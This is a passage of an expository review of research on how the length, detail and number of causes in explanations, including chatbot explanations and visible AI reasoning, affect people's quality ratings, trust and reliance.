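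All four researchers drew the diagrams together and agreed on one for each answer. They acknowledge that the process is somewhat subjective. Nobody else coded the answers independently, so it is hard to know whether another team would have counted the same causes.

### Length, causes and articulation together

An answer with more reasons usually needs more words, so the researchers put the number of reasons and the number of words into one regression, then added perceived articulation. The table shows how each measure relates to quality, first alone and then adjusted for the others in the same model.

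| Measures in the model | Word count | Root causes | Articulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | .60 (p = .004) | .64 (p = .005) | .79 |
| Word count and root causes | .52 (p = .02) | .51 (p = .03) | |
| All three | .26 (p = .27) | .43 (p = .08) | .44 (p = .04) |

In a model that included both word count and the number of root causes, each predicted higher quality ratings when the other was held constant. Length was therefore not merely a stand-in for the number of causes, though it could still be a stand-in for other things that take up words, such as evidence and examples.

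Once articulation is in the model, length is no longer a significant predictor, but the estimate for length is too imprecise to prove that good writing matters and length doesn't. A rough 95 percent interval around .26 runs from −.2 to .6, which includes the .52 from the previous model. The number of root causes also misses the usual threshold of .05 in the model with articulation, so dismissing length because it isn't significant would imply that causes don't matter either.

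The regression doesn't show why long answers seem articulate, so the drop has several possible explanations. Skilled writers may both write more and explain better, in which case adjusting for articulation rightly removes a misleading relation. Or length may make an answer seem articulate and thereby raise its rating, in which case the adjustment hides a real effect of length. As in the driving study, people who liked an answer may also have been generous on the other scales, so adjusting for articulation could partly mean adjusting for quality itself.

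Another model included perceived expertise, or how strongly raters believed an expert had written the answer. Length and root causes remained significant predictors, but rated complexity did not. This is some evidence that sounding expert isn't the only reason long answers get high ratings. However, with four predictors and only 24 answers, the model's results can easily change if one or two answers change.

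The researchers also tested many relations. They reported that six of the 20 rated attributes would survive a strict correction for multiple tests (p < .0025), including articulation and whether the parts of the answer fitted together. Word count and root causes would both narrowly miss that threshold. The experiment gives good reason to think that length and causes each matter, but it is quite uncertain how large the two effects are and which is larger.

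### Joining two answers

For their second experiment, the researchers wrote two answers, A and B, to each of six questions, using material from Reddit, Wikipedia and other websites. The two answers gave entirely different reasons but were roughly equal in length, detail and number of mechanisms. A third version, AB, combined A and B. Ninety people each read one version for every question, so 30 people rated each text.

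On all six questions, people rated the quality of the joined answer, AB, higher than the average for the single answers, A and B. Of the 90 participants, 75 gave higher average ratings to the joined answers they read than to the single ones.

These comparisons slightly favor the joined answers. Suppose people rate A at 4, B at 6 and AB at 6. AB beats the average of 5, even though adding A to B didn't raise the rating. A stricter test is whether AB did better than whichever half people liked more. It was clearly better on three questions, and the difference on a fourth was close to significant (p = .07). On the other two, about the plague and vaccines, the difference was far from significant (p = .3 and .77). Joining the answers often helped, but less consistently than one would think from the figure of 75 out of 90.

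Joining two texts of similar length roughly doubles the number of words, so the versions differ in more than the number of mechanisms, which is the only difference the researchers describe. Their own checks show that readers noticed more than the additional mechanisms. On every question, people rated AB as more detailed than either half (p < .001 each time). They also rated it as having more mechanisms, but on one question that difference was not significant (p = .12). The experiment therefore shows that adding a second set of reasons, along with the words needed to state them, tends to improve ratings, but it can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the words.

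The full explanation could have been written at about the same length as one half of it. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) summarises the answers to a question about why China's population was not falling under its one-child policy. One half of the explanation was that ethnic minorities and rural people were exempt. The other half, summarised in 17 words, was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fine. All of these reasons fit into 16 words: "Minorities and rural families are exempt, people live longer, and rich couples can pay the fine."

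The China question also shows that people may give credit for a reason without checking it. One of the answers gave a falling death rate as a reason, but the researchers note that the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. People still preferred the joined answer to the average of its halves. They may have assumed the text was true and judged only how well it would explain the population if it were.

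Before reading each answer, people said how many reasons a good answer should include. They thought most of the joined answers gave more reasons than that, yet none got a lower rating than either of its halves. The researchers found no sign that an answer could be too complex, but they only doubled the text, and readers might well find an answer with ten reasons tiresome.

### Adding details without adding causes

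The same four researchers came closer to testing the effect of padding in separate experiments. In one, 61 people read a news report about a landslide and rated several explanations of it. One explanation gave the exact slope of the hill, the size of the soil particles and the amount of vegetation. Another gave the same facts plus three irrelevant ones, including the colour of the particles and whether the plants were edible. People rated the two about equally. Another 61 people responded the same way to explanations of a poor strawberry harvest.

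The researchers then added one irrelevant detail to explanations of 12 everyday events, such as the name of the bar where a driver had been drinking before an accident. This lowered the average rating from 76 to 70 on a slider from "poor" to "excellent". With 12 different events, adding an irrelevant detail made almost no difference (75 without it and 74 with it). Irrelevant words did not clearly raise ratings in any of these experiments.

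These results make it less likely that the joined answers did well just because they were long. However, the irrelevant additions were short, and participants saw the padded and unpadded versions together, which made the padding easy to spot. Most chatbot users read only one explanation, so they have nothing to compare it with.

Relevant detail had a clearer benefit. People gave an average rating of 77 to explanations with specifics, such as eight vodka shots and three glasses of gin and tonic, and 67 to those with a general phrase like "an excessive amount of alcohol". They preferred the general wording when the precise term was obscure. Specific detail adds words but no additional cause, so it may partly explain why length predicted the quality of the Reddit answers even after adjustment for root causes.

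### The preference for simple explanations

A preference for more causes seems to contradict earlier research. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to explain the symptoms of an alien who had sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, while two other diseases each caused one of them. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

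In another experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how common each disease was. When the pair of diseases was ten times as likely as the single disease, over a third of the students still chose the single disease. As a group, the students took the figures into account, but they answered as though they had thought the single disease was about four times as likely as the pair before seeing any figures.

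The simpler explanation was also shorter. "Treda the alien has Tritchet's syndrome" has six words, and "Treda the alien has Morad's disease and a Humel infection" has ten. As in the joined answers, more causes meant more words, but here people preferred fewer of both. If length raises ratings at all, the effect is too weak to overcome an objection to the additional content.

People also show this preference when they rate explanations instead of choosing between them. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022), 233 adults rated both explanations in similar alien scenarios on 100-point scales. Some rated how satisfying the explanations were, and others rated how probable they were. On average, they rated the one-disease explanation 36 points higher. Adjusting for their estimates of how common the diseases were and how likely they were to produce the symptoms reduced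 the gap to about 27 points.

The most obvious difference between these tasks and the Reddit questions is whether one cause is enough. In Lombrozo's task, Tritchet's syndrome accounts for all of Treda's symptoms, so a second disease would add nothing to the explanation. Exemptions for rural families only partly explain China's population, so longer lives can be part of the explanation too. Zemla's group suggested that people want enough causes to make the event seem inevitable, and in Lombrozo's task one disease already makes the symptoms inevitable.

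Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, tested directly how the arrangement of causes affects people's preferences, in a study of 544 adults. People strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two separate effects to explain, as with Treda's symptoms. Their preference was weaker when there was one effect and the two causes had to act together to produce it. They preferred two causes when either could have produced the effect alone, so a need to account fully for the event can't be the only reason people want more causes. A reader who doubts one reason may be glad of another. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* notes that explanations are closely tied to argument and persuasion, where several reasons can make a stronger case than one.

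According to *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation is likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts well. They prefer simplicity more strongly for physical systems than for social ones. All eight Reddit questions concerned history, health, law or policy, where people probably expect events to have several causes.

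Zemla, Sloman and colleagues found in five further experiments that the preference for simplicity also weakens when explanations describe how a cause produces its effect (*Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations*). When explanations only list diseases, readers have little to judge except which explanation is more likely. Describing mechanisms gives readers more to understand, and the amount grows with the number of causes. This is perhaps the most useful distinction for AI explanations, since a system can either list the factors behind a decision or describe how they led to it.

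Some of the preference for simple explanations may come from their wording rather than the number of causes. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* found that the preference disappeared when the researchers described the complex explanation more accessibly, or when people had seen several similar scenarios, even though the number of causes stayed the same. Two made-up disease names are harder to keep in mind than one, and people may have been reacting to that difficulty.

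*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports that, in two studies with 766 people, participants relied on simplicity more when their goal was accuracy than when it was speed. Those who used it were also slower and more often right, which suggests that they weren't using it only to save effort. Ease of reading could still influence their judgments without their intending it, so the two findings are compatible, but they make it hard to treat simplicity as purely a shortcut or purely a matter of style.

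### Matching the explanation to the event

Lim and Oppenheimer proposed that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. They tested this in four studies with short descriptions of a company, a university, a baseball team and an employee. In the first three studies, complex events had three details and simple events had one. For example, people might read that a university was having a great year because of just its ranking, or because of its ranking, its graduates' jobs and its new students' grades. In the fourth study, every event had two details, and the complex version mixed good and bad news.

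| What people did | Number of people | Complex event | Simple event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be (1–9) | 286 | 5.59 | 4.95 |
| Wrote an explanation (average words) | 201 | 30.9 | 26.4 |
| Rated other people's explanations (rise in satisfaction per point of complexity) | 523 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Predicted complexity for mixed or consistent news (1–9) | 253 | 5.67 | 5.15 |

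All four results fit the proposal, though the differences in what people predicted and wrote are small. The explanations people wrote also bear on how to measure complexity. Two judges, who didn't know which version of the event the writer had seen, rated explanations of complex events as more complex, by about half a point on a ten-point scale. But those explanations had hardly any more causes (1.29 on average, against 1.26), and their Flesch-Kincaid grades were not significantly higher.

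Across all the explanations, the complexity ratings had a correlation of .87 with word count, .45 with the number of causes and .36 with the Flesch-Kincaid grade. The correlation with word count is close to the maximum possible. The judges agreed with each other at only .64, so even a perfect measure of what their ratings had in common could reach a correlation of only about .88 with their average. For texts of around 30 words, complexity ratings therefore come close to measuring length, and a finding that people like complex explanations may mean that they like longer ones.

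Lim and Oppenheimer selected explanations from across the range of complexity scores, and afterwards noticed that nearly all of them gave just one or two causes. The more complex explanations described those causes in greater depth, and people were more satisfied with them. Longer explanations can therefore get higher satisfaction ratings even when the number of causes barely changes. The extra words added detail, though, and some of the shortest answers may have been careless.

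Satisfaction rose with the complexity of the explanation for both simple and complex events, but about half as fast for simple ones. An explanation five points higher in complexity would gain about 2.6 points of satisfaction for a complex event and 1.2 for a simple one. If people wanted only a match, elaborate explanations of simple events should have satisfied them less. Lim and Oppenheimer call the result modest support for a preference for matching and suggest that people also have a general liking for complexity. The driving data were similar in that the relation between length and quality varied from scene to scene.

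Lim and Oppenheimer ran the fourth study partly because a longer description of an event might lead people to expect a longer explanation, so they kept the number of details the same. However, participants only predicted what they would want and didn't rate any explanations, so the study doesn't show whether complexity or length caused the higher satisfaction in the third study. The cause of the matching effect is also unknown. The researchers tried to test whether people trade off an explanation's probability against its fit with the facts, but couldn't interpret the results.

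### A larger collection of explanations

Studies with a few dozen texts reveal little about which features matter most. In 2023, Sulik, van Paridon and Lupyan reported on thousands of answers to "why?" questions on a range of subjects, written and rated by members of the public. The best predictors of satisfaction were functional content, which explains what something is for, and mechanistic content, which explains how it comes about. Either kind could make an answer satisfying. The driving study's finding about references to goals is similar.

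The people who wrote these answers were better at judging the answers' accuracy than at judging whether others would find them satisfying. The ability most closely associated with writing satisfying answers was solving insight problems, which are puzzles that often require looking at the question in a new way.

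## Chatbot answers with long and short explanations

People wrote the explanations in the driving study and the Reddit answers. *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; final journal version 2025) used explanations written by chatbots, with their length controlled. Participants reported their confidence in the chatbot's answers but did not rate the quality of the explanations.

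### Three lengths and three levels of certainty

Most of the questions came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from physics to world history. The researchers picked 350 for each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. They chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, the probability the model assigned to its own answer. A third model, GPT-4o mini (called GPT-4o in the paper), gave short answers to 336 trivia questions.

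For each of 40 questions, participants read the chatbot's answer and explanation, estimated the probability that the answer was correct, and then answered the question themselves. In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual way. Participants' average confidence was 77 percent for GPT-3.5's answers and 75 percent for PaLM 2's, but the models had answered 55 and 50 percent of the questions correctly.

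The second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Sixty people read explanations from GPT-3.5, 60 from PaLM 2 and 59 from GPT-4o mini. Each explanation came in one of three lengths and expressed one of three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"), making nine versions.

| Version | What the model had to write | Median words |
|---|---|---|
| Long | An explanation of why it was not sure, somewhat sure or sure of the answer | 115 |
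| Short | The same, but "very short" and in "as few words as possible" | 34 |
| Certainty only | One sentence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" | 9 |

These medians are for one set of explanations, and length varied by model. In an earlier version of the experiment, long explanations averaged 770 characters for GPT-3.5 and 441 for PaLM 2, and short ones averaged 227 and 123.

The researchers spread the nine versions evenly over the questions, whether or not the model's answer was right. A long or confident explanation was therefore no more likely to come with a right answer than a short or hesitant one.

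### More words, more confidence

People were more confident in an answer when it came with a long explanation than with a short one, and more confident with a short explanation than with a bare statement of certainty. The Bayes factor was 25 for the first comparison and above 100 for the second. A Bayes factor of 25 means that the data are 25 times as probable if explanation length affects confidence as they are if it doesn't. Researchers usually treat anything above 10 as strong evidence.

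The earlier version of the experiment mostly failed to find an effect of length, which is some reason for caution. It tested only the long and short explanations, with 40 people per model. With GPT-3.5, the Bayes factor was below 1 at every level of certainty, so the data leaned slightly towards no difference. With PaLM 2, longer explanations raised confidence only when the model had written that it was not sure (Bayes factor above 100). A modest effect would fit both experiments, since a larger experiment can detect a difference that a smaller one misses.

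Surprisingly, longer "not sure" explanations from PaLM 2 made people more confident in its answers. One possible reason is that the extra length left room for arguments supporting the answer. In an example from GPT-3.5, the long "not sure" explanation starts with a doubt about the answer and then gives a good argument for it.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

More confidence would be useful if people gave it to the right answers. The ability to do this is called discrimination, and the researchers measured it with the area under the curve (AUC). Take one correct and one incorrect answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the person was more confident in the correct one:

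$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_c N_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}\sum_{j=1}^{N_w} I(C_i > W_j)$$

Here $N_c$ and $N_w$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, $C_i$ and $W_j$ are their confidence scores, and $I$ is 1 if the correct answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives about 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Suppose someone reads short explanations of five answers. They give the three correct answers confidence scores of 88, 71 and 61, and the two wrong ones 80 and 55. Matching each correct answer with each wrong one makes six pairs. The 88 is higher than both wrong answers' scores, while the 71 and the 61 are higher than only the 55. The correct answer has the higher score in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

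Now suppose that a longer explanation always adds 10 points of confidence. The effect on discrimination depends on which answers get the longer explanations.

| Answers with longer explanations | Scores for correct answers | Scores for wrong answers | Average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88, 71, 61 | 80, 55 | 71 | 0.67 |
| All | 98, 81, 71 | 90, 65 | 81 | 0.67 |
| Only the correct ones | 98, 81, 71 | 80, 55 | 77 | 0.83 |
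| Only the wrong ones | 88, 71, 61 | 90, 65 | 75 | 0.33 |

Lengthening every explanation raises this reader's average confidence from 71 to 81 but does not change the AUC. Only 60 percent of the answers are correct, so the reader becomes more overconfident.

The real results were closest to the second row. The AUC was .54 for long explanations and .57 for the bare statements of certainty. People were no better at judging an answer with an explanation of over a hundred words than with only the question, the answer and a nine-word sentence. The difference of .03 is too small to show that long explanations did any harm.

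The models' own confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers much better, with AUCs of .75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and .78 for GPT-4o mini. The models' confidence therefore contained information about which answers to trust that the explanations did not convey to people.

### Length and certainty wording compared

The wording of certainty seems to have mattered much more than length. In the earlier version of the experiment, average confidence was 25 points lower for GPT-3.5's "not sure" explanations than for its usual ones (52 percent against 77), and 27 points lower for PaLM 2's (48 percent against 75). The same experiment found no clear effect of length for GPT-3.5. An exact comparison isn't possible for the final version, because Steyvers and colleagues show the averages for the three lengths only in a chart. The Bayes factors can't replace those averages because, like p values,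 they don't give the size of an effect.

A model that has to explain why it is unsure will also give reasons for doubt, so the comparison doesn't fully separate tone from content. But newer work suggests that tone has its own effect. In *Seeing the reasoning*, a 2026 experiment with 68 people on fact-checking tasks, a confident framing raised trust and confidence even when the reasoning was the same. Whether people saw the reasoning at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

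Wording can also help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, if it reflects how sure the model is. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by keeping only the ratings in which the explanation's wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as a "not sure" explanation for an answer to which the model had given a low probability.

| Model | AUC with usual explanations | AUC with matched wording | AUC of the model's own confidence |
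|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .589 | .694 | .751 |
| PaLM 2 | .602 | .652 | .746 |
| GPT-4o mini | .593 | .689 | .781 |

The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for low and high probability that worked best on these same ratings. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was .649, still better than .589.

Length could in principle carry the same information. If a chatbot gave longer explanations only when it was likely to be right, readers who trusted longer explanations would do better, as in the third row of the invented example.

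### Length as a cue to correctness

Steyvers and colleagues call their result a length bias. They interpret this to mean that people processed the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign that the answer was correct. They cite similar findings elsewhere, including one that people find longer peer reviews more persuasive even when the information is the same.

This reading fits the data well, since people's confidence rose with length but their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones did not. Relying on length may still have been reasonable, because human writers who know more about a question may well have more to say about it. The researchers assigned length without regard to correctness, so the experiment can't show how well length indicates correctness elsewhere.

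There are some reasons to think that the length of a chatbot's explanation is a poor guide to how much to trust its answer. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared the length of the reasoning that models write before answering with the time people need for the same problems. The two were weakly related for five reasoning models, with rank correlations of .16 to .30. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign of a hard problem, which is hardly a reason for more confidence in the answer. On factual questions, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that more reasoning led one model to attempt more answers and make more things up. In one case, its wording changed from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" as the reasoning continued.

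People may also take length as a sign of effort, as raters in the driving study could have done. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants used chatbots that displayed their "thinking". They commonly described the thinking time as effort spent on a good reply, and some connected this with trust. These self-reports support the idea but don't test it.

The instructions about length also changed the models' reasons, and some of the short explanations had worse ones. One physics question was about a moving cart that hits a second cart and sticks to it. The correct answer is that the two then have the same velocity. GPT-3.5's long "sure" explanation, at 138 words, mentions that the carts stick together and rules out two of the other options, kinetic energy and momentum, because the carts have different masses. The short version, at 32 words, relies on the false claim that velocity is conserved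 in collisions. The short "not sure" version is worse still because it ends by giving a different option as the correct answer.

Readers had good reason, apart from length, to trust these short explanations less. But some of the extra length in the long versions was padding. The long "somewhat sure" explanation concludes at least three times that the carts have the same velocity. Because the long versions added both repetition and real information, the experiment can't separate their effects.

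Even if the long explanations had better reasons in them, they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, probably because most people couldn't judge the reasons. In the earlier version, participants who had GPT-3.5's help got 50 percent of the questions right, about the same as the model. Across both models, participants kept the chatbot's answer 82 percent of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right in 32 percent of cases, while the chatbot's had been right in 45 percent. People who thought they knew a topic well were not clearly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it (AUC .600, against .579 for the others).

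The length effect could be weaker among experts. A physics teacher, for example, would notice that velocity isn't conserved and might pay little attention to the explanation's length. But many people ask chatbots about things they don't know, and the experiment represents that situation fairly well.

### Visible reasoning from newer models

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are several generations old. Many chatbots now also show some of their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can be much longer than the explanations Steyvers and colleagues used.

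*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) is the best newer test of explanation length. In the study, 752 people acted as hiring managers, with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates, each with scores for education and experience. For each candidate, they made their own decision, read the advice, and then made a final decision, earning 7.5 cents for each correct one.

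One group saw only the advice, after a message that the AI was thinking. A second group also saw a brief passage of reasoning, and a third saw an extensive one. The extensive passage gave three reasons for the decision, and the brief one gave only the first. In Chen and colleagues' printed example, the extensive passage is about 180 words long and the brief one about 60, roughly the same ratio as between the long and short explanations from GPT-3.5.

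For the last 20 candidates, participants also saw a score for personality fit. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score. The table shows how often people's final decisions agreed with the AI.

| Reasoning shown | First 20 candidates | Last 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% |

Showing some reasoning made people agree with the AI more often, especially when they had information the AI lacked. Tripling the length added less than one point of agreement in either half, and the brief and extensive groups did not differ significantly, even though the extensive passages contained more reasons as well as more words. The additional agreement also had a drawback. The personality score improved people's accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, but only by 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive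 reasoning.

Agreement is an imprecise measure, though, because it includes people who had already reached the same decision as the AI, whatever they thought of its reasoning. Agreement was also near 90 percent in the first half, which left little room for it to rise. Asking for a probability estimate for each piece of advice, as in the Steyvers experiments, might have revealed a small effect of length. Testing only two lengths can't show whether some length in between works best, as *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found for spotting a chatbot's mistakes.

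Still, both sets of experiments give stronger evidence for an effect of going from no reasons to a few than of going from a few to many. Studies that only compare an explanation with none also find an effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding an explanation made people more confident and more likely to rely on a chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61 to 63 percent.

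### Full reasoning and its summary

The hiring experiment used a tidied version of Gemini's reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people the full text of a model's reasoning. They gave eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam to high school graduates, who knew some science but mostly couldn't solve the problems. The model, DeepSeek R1, had answered four of the eight correctly. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

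| What people saw with the question | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Separate argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

People accepted somewhat more answers when shown the full reasoning than when shown its summary. But with about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, even the nine-point difference for right answers could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures only partly support this, because people accepted wrong answers about as often with the full reasoning as with no explanation.

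The last column, which is more relevant to quality ratings, shows how often people felt that the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The full reasoning did worst on this measure, even though people who saw it accepted right answers most often. This is a good reason not to treat confidence in an answer as a measure of satisfaction with its explanation.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), separate groups answered questions about different versions of DeepSeek R1's reasoning. People who saw the full text reported more mental effort and frustration than those who saw summaries or explanations written afterwards. The style of the full reasoning could be as much of a problem as its length, because the model writes it while working towards an answer and not for a reader.

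### Differences in length within conversations

Answers often differ much less in length in ordinary use. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of about 400 people, fitting a chatbot's answers to the user's situation made them 21 words longer on average. Neither length nor readability predicted the study's confidence-based measure of persuasion. Personalisation also changed length, so a model that includes both can't fully separate their effects. But there was no significant relation within any of the groups either, where the correlations were at most .18. An effect of length that appears when 34-word answers are compared with 115-word ones may be too weak to notice when the difference is about 20 words.

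The share of a chatbot's text that is explanatory could matter more than the number of words. Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people discussed political issues with a chatbot. When more of the chatbot's text was explanatory, people's confidence in their own understanding rose more. Their knowledge also improved, but only to the extent that they engaged with the material, which the researchers measured by the language of reasoning and doubt in their messages. The researchers did not assign the amount of explanation, so curious users may have both asked for more of it and learned more.

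## Recommendations and decisions explained in more or less detail

In the chatbot and hiring experiments, people seemed to respond more to getting a few reasons than to getting many. If that is generally true, more explanation may make no difference beyond a certain length. Experiments on recommendations are a good test of this, because researchers can present the same route, restaurant or insurance policy with a short or long explanation. In nearly all of them, though, the longer explanation also contains more information.

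### A threshold in route recommendations

In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) gave people AI recommendations for choosing a route, with AI-generated explanations in Japanese. The choice was a matter of preference, with no correct answer. In the first experiment, people trusted and accepted the recommendations more when they came with an explanation, but the explanation's length (100 or 300 characters) made no significant difference.

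The second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted more recommendations when the explanations had 300 or 1,000 characters than when they had 50. Acceptance did not differ significantly among 100, 300 and 1,000 characters, and length had no significant effect on trust ratings. Maehigashi and Yamada conclude that lengthening an explanation beyond a threshold, in this case about 100 characters or 50 English words, doesn't change people's decisions. At the same ratio, the other lengths would be about 25, 150 and 500 words.

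A threshold like this could have several explanations. Fifty words may be enough to give the main reasons for a route, such as less traffic or a nicer view, and further reasons may seldom change anyone's preference. Or people may stop reading after a few sentences, in which case a designer should put anything important first. There may also be no sharp cut-off, and the benefit of additional text may just shrink until an experiment can no longer detect it.

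The position of the threshold is also quite uncertain, because Maehigashi and Yamada do not report that 100 characters did better than 50. To see why this matters, suppose 250 people see an explanation of each length, and each person makes one decision.

| Characters | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 66% |
| 300 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 73% |

Here acceptance is significantly higher with 300 and 1,000 characters than with 50, and no other difference is significant. The real experiment shows the same pattern, but here acceptance rises by 6 points up to 100 characters and by 7 points beyond that. The 95 percent interval for the difference between 100 and 1,000 characters runs from −1 to 15 points, so the true benefit could be zero or quite large.

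A lack of significance therefore doesn't show that two lengths are equally good. To show that, researchers would have to set the largest difference they are willing to ignore and find that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. With a limit of 5 percentage points, this would take roughly 700 people per length, even if both groups accepted the same share of recommendations.

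There is still some reason to think the benefit levels off. In the driving study's chart, each doubling of length seemed to raise quality by about the same amount. If acceptance of routes followed that rule, going from 100 to 1,000 characters (ten times as long) would help more than going from 50 to 300 (six times as long). Only the difference between 50 and 300 was significant. That could be chance, but it fits a curve that flattens out better than one that rises by the same amount with each doubling.

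The experiment controlled the number of characters, but an explanation that is 20 times as long probably also has more reasons, so the improvement from 50 to 300 characters could come from the extra length or the extra reasons. The result also doesn't contradict the rise in confidence that Steyvers and colleagues found between chatbot explanations of about 34 and 115 words, since those lengths are on either side of 50 words.

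### Two, three or four reasons

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) set the number of reasons directly in *Effects of Feature-Based Explanation and Its Output Modality on User Satisfaction*. They asked 121 people to imagine looking for a restaurant on a family trip to Florence. Each person judged 12 recommended restaurants, with explanations that named two, three or four features, such as the food and the price. Fifty-five people read the explanations and 66 heard them in a synthetic voice. Participants rated whether the explanation gave enough information, whether it made clear why the system recommended the restaurant, and whether they would enjoy using such a system. The researchers averaged the three ratings into one satisfaction score out of 5.

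| Format | Two features | Three features | Four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.51 | 4.15 | 4.14 |
| Voice | 4.00 | 3.94 | 4.02 |

Readers were clearly more satisfied with three features than with two, but a fourth added little or nothing. Across both formats, the difference between three and four features was 0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.04. The upper end of a rough 95 percent interval, 0.12, is less than half of the 0.30-point gain with the third feature. This is stronger evidence than the route study's that satisfaction levels off, though the average includes listeners, for whom the number of features made no significant difference.

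It is less clear that three is the right number, because the features weren't equally useful. The third was usually walking distance, and the family in the scenario wanted a restaurant within ten minutes' walk. The fourth was usually good service, which the scenario didn't mention, so it added little relevant information. The simplest explanations grew from 12 words to 19 with the third feature, but only to 21 with the fourth.

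Another part of the experiment supports this interpretation. Half of the explanations also included a remark about families, usually that the atmosphere was relaxing for a family dinner. Among written explanations with three features, those with this remark averaged 4.25, compared with 4.05 for those without it. Readers apparently still found a fourth fact somewhat useful if it was relevant to their trip.

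In a pilot study, 31 people ranked 12 explanations of a single restaurant by whether they gave enough information. They ranked explanations with four features about one place higher than those with three. They saw all the versions together, which makes it easy to notice when one leaves something out.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues looked for a similar limit in explanations of credit risk. They recruited 280 people to judge a model's predictions about loan applicants, along with explanations that named one, two or three features of the applicant. Participants rated on a four-point scale whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying.

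About 35 percent of ratings for sufficient detail were positive when explanations had one feature, 50 percent when they had two and 60 percent when they had three. Positive ratings for understandability rose from under 75 percent with one feature to over 80 percent with two, then fell slightly with three. So people may want more detail even when it makes an explanation a little harder to understand, which a single quality score averaging the two ratings would not show.

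The best number of features also depended on the form of the explanation. Each participant saw one of three forms:

- a plain explanation, which gave the features behind the prediction
- a counterfactual one, which named a change that would reverse the prediction
- a complex counterfactual one, which combined changes in an "even if" sentence and concluded that the prediction would stay the same

With each added feature, plain explanations became more understandable, ordinary counterfactual ones stayed about the same, and complex ones became less understandable. Satisfaction can also fall when lists of formal rules get longer.

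Under half of the ratings for the most complex explanations were positive for sufficient detail, even though these explanations contained the most detail. People may not give an explanation credit for details they can't follow. The exact percentages may not be reliable, because Liedeker and colleagues also report that understandability was only about 75 percent for the best combinations of form and number of features. That is hard to reconcile with an average above 80 percent for all explanations with two features.

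The plain explanations started with the most important feature and added others in order of importance, so the third reason was weaker than the first by design. If people valued each reason according to its importance, each added reason would raise ratings by less than the one before, even if nobody minded the extra reading. Both this study and the restaurant study varied the amount of information, and the number of words increased with it.

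### Brief and detailed explanations

Many experiments compare only a brief explanation with a detailed one, so they can show which of the two people prefer but not at what point more detail stops helping.

In an early example, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to explain moves as a player might in *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The training data were over 2,000 spoken explanations from 60 players. One network received only the part of the screen near the frog, and its explanations tended to be short and about the immediate move. The other received the whole screen, and its explanations were fuller and looked further ahead.

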